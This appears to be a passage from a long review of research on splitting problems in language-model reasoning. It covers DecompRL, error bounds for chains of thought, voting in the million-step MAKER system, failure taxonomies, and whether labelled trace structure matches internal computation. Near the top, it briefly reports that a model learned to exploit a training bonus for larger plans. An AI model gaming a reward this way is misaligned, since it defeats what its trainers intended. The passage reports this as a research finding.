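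The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems for which Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one program that passed every test.

| Tokens per problem | Whole programs, trained with GRPO | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

Dividing was worse at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens and better from 50,000. At 500,000 tokens, it led the best method that wrote whole programs by two points, or about six of the 279 problems. That method was designed for repeated attempts and reached 46%. The benefit of dividing also depends on having tests that can identify a working program. Decugis and colleagues recommend training models to divide problems when the goal is to solve hard ones, but think ordinary training is more efficient when a model is already good at the task. Other researchers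 train models to divide problems for speed. In *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, the model assigns subtasks to workers that run in parallel.

The plans also shrank during training. A plan with one function is the same as writing the whole program, so the model was gradually returning to ordinary generation, as also happened when Liang and colleagues set no minimum. Decugis and colleagues tried adding a bonus for larger plans, but the model learned to exploit it.

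Models may also need separate training in combining parts. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to update lists, trees and other data structures. They trained one version on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3] (positions count from 0). They trained another on sequences of operations, such as the same insertion followed by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

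Training on single operations often made the model better at them but helped little on sequences, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and generally preserved or improved it on single operations. This supports Liang and colleagues' decision to train on whole problems instead of isolated parts.

The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge. Both versions were almost perfect on the separate operations. As the problems grew, accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero for the version trained on single operations, and fell a lot even for the version trained on whole tasks.

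## When splitting a problem lowers the error and when it raises it

Splitting a problem raised accuracy in some of these experiments and lowered it in others. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, answering a question means choosing one of many possible answers, and a chain of thought is a series of smaller choices that narrow the possibilities. Each smaller choice is less error-prone because it has fewer options, but every extra choice is another chance to go wrong. Splitting therefore helps only when the benefit of having fewer options per choice outweighs the added risk of making more choices.

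### A product against a sum

The argument begins with a model choosing one of m options. The model has learned from D examples, spread evenly over the options. Each input is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is the "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent ways inputs differ.

1. With more options, there are fewer examples of each one. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest example with the same answer grows in proportion to m^(1/d) and shrinks as D grows, in proportion to D^(−1/d).
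2. More options also crowd the space. The regions that belong to different answers lie closer together, so the model's probabilities have to change faster from one point to the next, at a rate that grows at least as fast as m^(1/d).
3. The error is at most the distance multiplied by the rate of change.

Multiplying the two gives:

error ≤ c × m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

The constant c and the amount of data are the same for every choice, so c × D^(−1/d) can serve as a unit of cost. Answering directly then costs N^(2/d) units. In a chain of choices, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. If exactly one path leads to each answer, the numbers of options multiply to N, which gives:

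direct answer: m₁^(2/d) × m₂^(2/d) × … × mₙ^(2/d)

chain of choices: m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)

The same terms appear in both lines, multiplied in one and added in the other. The product is far bigger than the sum when the terms are large, but smaller when they are close to 1.

If d is 4, the error from a choice is the square root of the number of options. Choosing directly among 10,000 answers gives an error of 100 units, while four choices among ten options each give a total of 4 × √10, or about 12.6. With only 4 possible answers, a direct choice gives 2 units and two choices between two options give 2 × √2, or about 2.83. Splitting one choice into two equal ones lowers the error only when there are more than 16 possible answers. At 16, both methods give 4 units.

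The number of choices matters too. These are the costs for 10,000 answers, again with d = 4:

| Number of choices | Options per choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 12.56 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 14.23 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 21.34 |

For a given number of choices, the cost is lowest when they all have the same number of options. Three choices among 100, 10 and 10 cost 16.3 units, compared with 13.9 for three equal ones. Calculus then gives the best number of options per choice and the best number of choices:

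best number of options = e^(d/2)

best number of choices = (2/d) × ln N

With d = 4, these are about 7.4 options and, for 10,000 answers, about 4.6 choices. Longer chains do worse.

A model can still write a longer chain than it needs, because several paths may lead to the same answer. Suppose it makes eight choices instead of four, each among ten options. That gives 100 million paths to the same 10,000 answers, so Nadgir and colleagues count each choice as one among √10, or about 3.2, effective options. The cost rises from 12.65 to 14.23. But if the original chain had two choices, each among 100 options, doubling its length would cut the cost from 20 to 12.65. Extra reasoning therefore helps when the steps are large and hurts when they are already small.

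### What the argument assumes

This comparison uses upper limits on the error, not the errors themselves. If the error of a model's direct answers is far below its limit, a chain could do worse than answering directly even where the formula gives the chain a lower limit.

The formula is also doubtful when there are few options. A choice with only one option cannot go wrong, but the formula assigns it one unit of error. If we subtract that unit from every choice, picking among 4 answers has an error of 1 unit when done directly and 0.83 when split into two choices, so splitting now helps. Splitting further would then always help, and there would be no best length. A model can make a mistake even where only one continuation makes sense, so some fixed error per step is plausible. But the best length depends on the size of that error, which the derivation doesn't establish.

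The results also depend heavily on d. The best number of options per choice is about 7 at d = 4 and about 22,000 at d = 20, where splitting a choice in two would lower the error only with more than a million possible answers. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that d is hard to estimate for real problems. When they fitted their formula to errors in image classification, they got d = 6.45 and called this close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5. The best number of options is about 25 at d = 6.45 and about 1,800 at d = 15.

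Finally, they assume that the model already knows which next steps are plausible and can only err by picking the wrong one. This leaves out the difficulty of finding a good split. It also leaves out combining the parts, because each choice in the tree only narrows the set of answers. In the AIME problem about a hundred ordered numbers, by contrast, the model has to find two values separately and then subtract one from the other.

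### Evidence from small models and large ones

The image test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Nadgir and colleagues merged or split the categories into different numbers of groups and trained a model on each version. The error grew with the number of groups roughly as the formula predicts when similar categories were grouped together. When the groups were random, the error hardly changed with their number. They explain that a random group occupies many separate regions of the space, which breaks one of their assumptions.

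The experiments tested chains of choices on small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. Each problem was a tree of true-or-false values, and the model had to work out one value at the end of a branch by following the path from the root. Errors were lowest when the tree branched equally at every level. As predicted, lengthening the paths raised the error for trees with few branches and lowered it for trees with many. The results support the theory well on problems built to have the structure it assumes.

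The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 five sets of instructions, ranging from showing only the important steps to checking each step twice, and compared error with answer length. On GSM8K and MATH-500, Qwen's error was lowest at an intermediate length. For DeepSeek-V3, they divided the AIME problems into four groups by answer length and chose the boundaries "to achieve the clearest signal", but the group with the longest answers still showed no clear best length. They say these experiments do not definitively prove that a best length exists. The instructions also mostly added explanation and checking, so the experiment is better evidence about verification than about dividing a problem into smaller choices.

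### Many small steps

A common objection to long reasoning is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and every step has to be right, the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of completing a million is practically zero.

This is consistent with the product-against-sum argument, which also adds up the errors of all the steps. More steps are better if the error per step falls quickly as the steps get smaller. If it stays at 0.1% however small the step, each extra step only adds risk.

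Another option is to correct errors along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier work had found that leading reasoning models usually managed up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and failed almost completely beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

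The MAKER system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next call. Each call leaves out the rest of the history, so a long and confusing context cannot build up.

MAKER then makes the model vote. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one reply is k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the chance that the vote picks the right move is:

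P(right move) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, a small lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required | Chance that one move is right | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99.9% | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 99.9999% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9999999% | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of 3 and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training that they estimated was the cheapest of the proprietary models they compared. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have cost less, but they found OpenAI's API more reliable than the service that hosted gpt-oss-20B. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

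The calculation in the table assumes that errors are independent. If the model tends to misread a particular position, repeated votes will confirm the mistake. MAKER therefore discards replies that are longer than about 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Feng and colleagues also found that shorter traces are more often right, but difficulty is less likely to explain the pattern in MAKER, where every call involves the same kind of move. The first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce, and discarding the suspect replies reduced that number. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

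Splitting makes the voting affordable. If each call had to produce a group of m moves, two replies would agree only if all m moves matched. This multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m−1), according to the researchers' formula. With p = 99.9%, groups of 1,000 moves cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and groups of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times as much. *DecompRL* similarly benefits from splitting, because small functions are easy to recombine and test.

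The experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long plan. It doesn't show that a model can make one, because the prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step. They say they separated execution from insight on purpose, and they leave the automatic discovery of good splits as an open question. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well, since each step has only one correct reply and a program can check whether two replies match exactly.

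### Splitting badly, solving badly and stopping late

When a model splits a problem itself, errors can enter at several stages. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) separated three of these stages in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models records of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack played with some unusual rules, and asked them to work out the rules. For example, a chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

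Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules, but reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models on the unusual ones. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the DeepSeek-R1 tested was a 32-billion-parameter version, much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

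Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of updates to a belief. If e is the distance between the current belief and the right answer, each step changes it like this:

new e = (1 − γα) × old e − γε

Here α is how well the subproblem targets the model's remaining error, ε is random error in solving it, and γ is how much the model updates its belief in response. Suppose e is 10, γ is 0.5 and there is no random error. A perfectly targeted subproblem (α = 1) reduces e to 5, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it at 10, and a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it to 12.5.

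A bad split (α too low) and a bad solution (ε too large) therefore appear separately in the equation. The third failure is stopping at the wrong time. Jin and colleagues present a theorem that the expected squared error falls up to some number of steps and then rises, but the equation alone doesn't produce such a curve. If the aim, the random error and the size of the updates stay the same on average, each step also corrects part of the earlier random error. Starting from a squared error of 100, with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and random error with a variance of 4, the sequence is 100, 26, 7.5, 2.9 and so on towards 1.3, without ever rising. Longer reasoning does harm only if something gets worse along the way, such as the choice of subproblems.

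Two people also classified failed traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 mini. Adding up the counts for the three models gives these shares:

| Game | Failures | Bad split | Bad solution | Stopped too early or too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3,659 | 4.7% | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 12.1% | 82.0% | 5.8% |
| Dice | 151 | 6.0% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Blackjack | 191 | 7.9% | 87.4% | 4.7% |

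Most failures were errors in solving the parts. In half of all failures, the model did arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as the suits of cards. In the other solving errors, it generalised a rule from too few examples or made one up.

Jin and colleagues then tested a remedy for each stage:

- For splitting, a template told the model to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against new cases.
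- For solving, worked examples showed how to find a rule without arithmetic.
- For stopping, a limit of 1,000 tokens cut reasoning short.

All three remedies raised accuracy on the unusual rules. Using them together usually worked best, with gains of 20 to 40 points on several chess and dice rules, but sometimes one remedy alone did better.

The template helped most in chess and blackjack, even though bad splits were most common in Texas Hold'em. In chess, it was the most useful single remedy, although fewer than 5% of failures were bad splits. This may be because the template also has the model check its rules, which should catch bad solutions. The stages are also hard to tell apart in a trace. A model that adds up the values of some cards has arguably chosen the wrong subproblem, but this counts as a bad solution in the classification.

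### When correct parts give a wrong whole

None of these three categories covers a failure to combine the parts. Jin and colleagues call the third "summary error", but it concerns when the model stops. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the combining step by joining the partial answers with fixed rules.

Splitting an addition problem can give a wrong answer even when each part is solved correctly. To add 47 and 38, a model can add the tens digits (4 + 3 = 7) and the units digits (7 + 8 = 15). Writing the two results side by side gives 715 instead of 85, because the 1 in 15 isn't carried. In an example from Shin and colleagues with longer blocks of digits, 1160 + 2245 becomes 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and joining the results gives 33105 instead of 3405.

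A small transformer trained to add numbers of 3 to 7 digits got no sums right when it answered directly on numbers of 8 to 23 digits. When a program split each sum into blocks the model could handle and joined the results, 23.2% of the answers were right. This nearly matches the 23.3% of test sums that had no carry between blocks. With random digits, each boundary between blocks has about an even chance of a carry, so longer sums, which have more boundaries, fail more often. At 23 digits, only 4.0% were right.

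The same method worked far better on other tasks. In one, the model had to write a series of Bash commands, such as one that keeps the first five lines of a text and another that sorts them. Joining the commands with the pipe symbol, which passes each command's output to the next, is always valid. In MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the answer to each sub-question goes into the next.

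| Task | Direct answer | Split and joined | Direct answer after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through 2–13 connected rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Longest run of one symbol, 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Bash, 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| MuSiQue, two facts (Qwen3.5-9B) | 43.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| MuSiQue, four facts (Qwen3.5-9B) | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |

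Shin and colleagues summarise these results with a simple bound, which they state for training labels but which applies equally to answers:

error after splitting ≤ chance that any part is wrong + chance that correct parts give a wrong whole

Splitting is certain to lower the error if the right-hand side of the bound is smaller than the error of a direct answer. The bound holds whether or not the errors in different parts are independent. It also explains why even a faulty joining rule helped with addition, where the direct answers were always wrong. The same rule would make a model much less accurate if it could already answer most of the questions correctly.

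The models in the last column of the table solved the parts of each problem, a program joined the parts, and the models then trained on the result as an answer to the whole problem. For addition, the program discarded every sum with a carry between blocks. Without this filter, accuracy reached 33.5% instead of 93.7%. By the last round, 83.5% of the unfiltered training answers were wrong, nearly all because of the joining rule, so more accurate parts would not have fixed the problem.

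The filtered model learned to handle carries between blocks even though the filter had removed all such examples. It had seen carries inside blocks and apparently applied this to other positions. It did not generalize in the same way for runs of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the joining rule takes the longer of the two separate runs and gives four. After training, the model still failed on most runs that were much longer across the join than on either side.

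In the AIME problem, the two values could be combined because one list of numbers achieved both. But when a carry or a run crosses a boundary, part of the answer depends on both blocks together, so the combining step needs some reasoning of its own. The MuSiQue results suggest that this step can be the hardest. When Qwen3.5-9B answered the two-fact training questions in steps, 8.9% of its first answers and 39.3% of its final answers differed from the reference. Not all of that increase comes from combining, because the final step requires a new fact as well as the earlier answer. The scoring also did not accept alternative names for the same thing.

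People or programs supplied the splits in all these tasks, so the results, like those of the million-step experiment, concern what happens once a good split is available.

### A part can be harder than the whole

The case for splitting also depends on a part being easier for the model than the whole problem. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a part was apparently no easier for DeepSeek-R1.

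| Question | Reasoning tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers from 1 to 10 | 525 | 75% |
| Square 55 | 1,197 | 38% |
| Add the numbers from 1 to 10, then square the sum | 817 | 50% |

The sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is 55, so the third question combines the other two. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 380 more tokens when it only had to square 55 than when it had to find the sum and square it, and its accuracy was 12.5 points lower on the squaring question. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reverses the accuracy result, reporting the drop on the combined question.

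The accuracy figures are weak evidence in either direction. All three could come from eight attempts per question, the number Zhang and colleagues used in their main tests. If so, the 12.5-point difference comes from a single answer. It's also surprising that DeepSeek-R1 would fail to square 55 most of the time, and the example doesn't show what went wrong.

The main test is broader. Zhang and colleagues paired 500 mathematics problems from different subjects and asked ten reasoning models to solve the problems separately and as pairs. They argue that a model which uses its reasoning efficiently should write about as much for two unrelated problems together as for the two separately. They measured the departure from this as:

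deviation = total of |tokens for the pair − tokens for the two separately| / total tokens for the two separately

A model that follows the rule exactly scores 0. The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53. If two problems take 2,000 and 3,000 tokens separately, a deviation of 0.4 means the pair takes 3,000 or 7,000 tokens together instead of 5,000.

Trace length is therefore a poor guide to how much work a problem takes. But the score does not show whether the models wrote too much or too little for the pairs. Some of the deviation must also be noise, because trace length varies between attempts, so even a model that followed the rule on average would score above 0.

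Zhang and colleagues also trained four models to follow the rule more closely. They had a larger model solve each problem and each pair eight times, chose the three correct solutions whose lengths came closest to adding up, and trained the smaller models on those. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points. Other copies of the models, trained on correct solutions chosen at random, improved by 1.7 to 3.0 points, so choosing by length added between 1.2 and 3.1 points. Choosing by length may have helped by teaching the models to spread their effort more sensibly over the parts of a problem. It may also have changed the overall length of their traces, which would affect accuracy because the test cut them off at 10,240 tokens.

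## Whether the labelled structure of a trace matches the computation inside the model

Nadgir and colleagues model a chain of thought as a series of choices, which assumes that the steps in the text are also steps in the computation. People who interpret counts of splits and checks often assume the same. Testing this requires comparing a description of how the steps in a trace relate to one another with a separate measurement of how they affect one another inside the model. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ReasoningFlow* and found that the two hardly matched.

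### Traces as graphs

ReasoningFlow turns a trace into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links run from earlier steps to later ones. A step is a sentence, or part of one if its parts serve different functions. ReasoningFlow labels each step the model writes with one of eight types, such as planning, fact, reasoning or reflection, and each link with one of 14 relations. For example, "infer" links a premise to its consequence, "execute" links a plan to the step that carries it out, and "attack" links a step to a later one that contradicts it.

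The label "Decompose" connects a broad plan to a narrower one. This fragment, written for illustration, applies the labels to the AIME problem about a hundred ordered numbers.

| Step | Text | Type | Links from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The positive numbers sum to 1/2, the negative ones to −1/2. | Reasoning | Infer, from the problem |
| 2 | Now I need the largest x₇₆ − x₁₆. | Planning | Proceed, from 1 |
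| 3 | First, how large can x₇₆ be? | Planning | Decompose, from 2 |
| 4 | 25·x₇₆ ≤ 1/2, so it is at most 1/50. | Reasoning | Execute, from 3; infer, from 1 |
| 5 | Next, how low can x₁₆ go? | Planning | Decompose, from 2 |
| 6 | 16·x₁₆ ≥ −1/2, so it is at least −1/32. | Reasoning | Execute, from 5; infer, from 1 |
| 7 | The difference is at most 41/800. | Reasoning | Infer, from 4 and 6 |
| 8 | Let me check that one list can give both. | Planning | Verify, from 7 |

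The whole decompose-and-combine sequence is visible here. Steps 3 and 5 branch off from the same plan, and step 7 uses both results. But the number of "decompose" links doesn't reliably match the number of splits. Under the annotation guide, a link also gets this label when a model repeats a plan as a heading without dividing the problem. And if a model writes "Left side:" and later "Right side:" without announcing the split, the link is labelled "proceed".

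Four of the researchers labelled by hand 31 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Gemini models then labelled another 1,260 traces, which contain about 248,000 steps. These came from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b) and two ordinary models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B), each responding to 30 AIME problems, 198 GPQA questions and 24 debate topics.

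### Similar shapes, frequent checks and unused errors

To compare models, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues counted how often one type of step leads to another through each relation. They measured the difference between two models' counts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B differed by 0.083, but R1 and QwQ, the reasoning models built from the same two families, differed by only 0.010. Reasoning training therefore seems to make the traces of different models more alike. It may reward the same habits in both families, or the developers may have used overlapping training data. The graphs still differ more by subject than by model, since they cluster by benchmark.

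The reasoning models checked individual steps more often than final answers, 19.1 times per trace compared with 6.1. In one chemistry trace, the model gives the mass of a group of atoms as 31, then checks that figure and changes it to 45. But one check can create two links, a "verify" link to the plan and a "support" link to the result, so the figure of 19.1 may count some checks twice.

When a later step explicitly contradicted an earlier one, the program judging correctness rated the later step correct 84% of the time and the earlier one 64%. The corrections helped on average, but most of them contradicted a step that the program had rated correct.

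Averaged over the three reasoning models and the two benchmarks with definite answers, 79.6% of wrong steps had no chain of links to a final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The researchers read 30 of the unused errors and found that the program had missed a link in 10% of them. In most of the others, the model had switched to a different approach or corrected itself. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest unused share of all on AIME, at 90%, but its share on GPQA was only 29%.

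An error with no labelled link to the answer may still affect it. When Feng and colleagues deleted abandoned attempts, the continuations became more accurate. A graph like the one above would probably mark such attempts as unused, but whether they are depends on the computation inside the model.

### Blocking the model's access to one step

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues took their measure of internal influence from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens while it processes a new one. To find how much step A influences a later step B:

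1. Run the model over the finished trace and record the probabilities it gives for each token in B.
2. Run it again on the same text, but block all attention from later tokens to step A.
3. Measure how far the probabilities in B have moved.

The change at each token is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

change = Σ p(t) × ln[ p(t) / q(t) ]

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with normal attention, and q(t) is its probability with A blocked. If blocking A makes no difference, the result is 0. If the model gives 90% to "9" and 10% to "0" with normal attention, but 50% to each with A blocked, the result is about 0.37. The influence score is the average of the logarithms of these values over the tokens in B.

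If the labels matched the computation, the pairs of steps with high scores should be the linked pairs. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B because the larger models did not fit on their hardware. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but no better than a rule that links each step to the steps just before it. In the fragment above, step 7 needs the results of steps 4 and 6 equally, but only step 6 comes immediately before it.

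They then examined 30 pairs that had some of the highest influence scores but no labelled link. The program had missed a link in seven of them. In the other 23, the steps had no connection in the text or were connected only through other steps. Any indirect connections weaken the finding a little, because those steps are still related in the text.

### What blocking can miss

The mismatch shows that the links do not predict this score. It is weaker evidence that the model ignores the structure a reader sees, because the score can miss real dependence in several ways.

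Blocking a step can understate its influence if the trace repeats it. If a trace states that x₇₆ is at most 1/50 and repeats this two sentences later, blocking the first statement hardly matters, because the model can still use the second. Reasoning models often repeat themselves, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not fully handle steps with several sufficient causes. Blocking can also miss indirect influence. An early plan may determine everything that follows, but once the later steps are written down, the model can continue from them without attending to the plan.

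Wording also affects the score, since a sentence can make the next one more predictable through its notation or phrasing alone. This would raise the scores of neighbouring sentences. Blocking a sentence also creates a kind of input that was absent from the model's training, so some of the change may come from the unfamiliar input itself.

*Thought Anchors* also describes a second method, which doesn't use blocking. The researchers cut a trace just before a sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They used only continuations in which the replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original. They used the same approach to test whether a sentence makes a particular later sentence more likely. They applied both methods to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with one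 correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems.

The two measures of influence agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20 across pairs of sentences and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking is meant to measure direct effects, whereas resampling also includes indirect ones. Still, such weak agreement makes a poor match between either measure and the labels hard to interpret.

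With resampling, the labels did predict influence. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt changed the distribution of final answers more than calculations or recalled facts did. In one trace, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplies five digits by four and heads for 20. The thirteenth sentence then proposes converting the number to decimal, and the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rises sharply. (A leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits.)

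When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations appeared to matter most. Both results can be true because a calculation supplies the number the answer needs, but once the model has chosen a calculation, it will usually carry it out. On this evidence, the sentence that sets up a subproblem can matter more than the reasoning that solves it. However, the "plan" label covers much more than decomposition, and ten problems are a small sample.

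Other measurements of a model's internal states may detect more of the structure that appears in the text. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Zhong, He and Mesgarani, who trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states and recovered the links between premises and conclusions in artificial logic problems. Such a classifier shows that the internal states contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

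### Directions that change behaviour

Researchers have also looked for patterns inside the model that correspond to labels, and then changed those patterns. For each token, a model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can shift these in one direction by adding a fixed list called a steering vector. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting such vectors changes how models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reason, for example by making them backtrack more. The label "backtracking" therefore corresponds to something inside these models that affects what they write.

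The same team then tested whether such directions could make an ordinary model reason better, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). They started with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each sentence's activations as a mix of a few recurring components. The versions they used had only 5 to 15 components. A language model named each component after reading the sentences that activated it most strongly.

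Next, they trained one steering vector per component for the base model, the model before any reasoning training. The base model then wrote the solutions, with the reasoning model running alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder identified the reasoning model's current component, and the matching vector steered the base model. They measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closed:

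gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

These are the results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Copying traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
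| QwQ-32B | Copying traces, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered 76% of the gap for four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but the printed scores give that average only if QwQ is included, and the four purely distilled models average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They also acknowledge that the figures for distilled models may be low because they failed to find the right vectors.

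The components clearly matter. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the component at random reduced this to 20% to 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. The method steered only 5% to 12% of tokens for these models, too few to determine whole solutions.

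This is better evidence for internal structure than any count of phrases, but it does not establish that the names are right. The vectors were trained to reproduce the reasoning model's next token, and the names played no part in that training, so a vector would work equally well under a different name. When a person named 15 of the components without seeing the program's names, eight names matched fully, six partly and one not at all. The person tended to describe the subject, as in "Calculate physical properties", while the program described a function, as in "Applying Known Formulas".

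The label "backtracking" may be wrong for one direction. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compares a "backtracking" vector taken from a reasoning model with one taken from its base model. The two have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point the same way. Either vector makes the reasoning model backtrack, but neither has this effect on the base model. The researchers suspect that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking and that the two models use it differently.

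Decomposition has had less attention in this work. The random-component test covers all the components together, so it doesn't show how much a vector for splitting problems would contribute.

### How far labellers agree

A label can also fail to match the computation because nobody can apply it consistently. The studies use different measures of agreement. Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa both correct for chance, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is suited to counts. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement.

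| Study | What the labellers judged | Who | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasoningFlow* | Type of each step | Two people | Alpha | 0.89 |
| *ReasoningFlow* | Links and their relations | Two people | Alpha | 0.92 |
| *ReasoningFlow* | Type of each step | Program and people | Alpha | 0.82 |
| *ReasoningFlow* | Links and their relations | Program and people | Alpha | 0.68 |
| *Societies of Thought* | Number of verifications | Program and a person | ICC | 0.98 |
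| *Societies of Thought* | Number of backtracks | Program and a person | ICC | 0.92 |
| *Societies of Thought* | Number of subgoals set | Program and a person | ICC | 0.56 |
| *Everyday Reasoners* | Style of a reasoning model's trace | Two people | Kappa | 0.29 |
| *Everyday Reasoners* | Style of an ordinary model's trace | Two people | Kappa | 0.15 |

The top and bottom rows differ partly because the labelling tasks differed. The ReasoningFlow labellers had helped create the scheme, and they labelled text that one of them had already divided into steps. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, two people gave each whole explanation a single label: formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Most disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed". Rebuilding the labels from simpler yes-or-no judgements improved agreement for the reasoning model, but raised kappa only from 0.15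 to 0.19 for the ordinary model.

The low figure for subgoals is the most relevant to decomposition. The labels in that row came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they agreed much better with GPT-5.2's labels (0.81) than with the person's (0.56). Two language models can therefore label subgoals similarly to each other but differently from a human reader. The comparison used only 30 traces and one person, so the exact figures are uncertain. Inconsistent labels usually make a real association look weaker than it is, which may be one reason why studies find clearer results for checking and backtracking than for decomposition.

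Agreement is also lower for the machine-made links in *ReasoningFlow* than for the hand-made ones, and all the paper's large-scale findings depend on the machine-made links. The program's links had an F1 score of 0.65 against labels that people made from scratch. (F1 combines the share of its links that were right with the share of the right links it found.) The score was 0.87 on other traces, where a person only corrected the program's output. Part of that difference may come from people accepting links they would not have drawn themselves.

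When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the labeller of R1's AIME traces, the share of errors that were unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors are unused therefore seems to hold regardless of the labeller, but the finer breakdown depends on which one is used.

### The same kind of trace, described as a conversation

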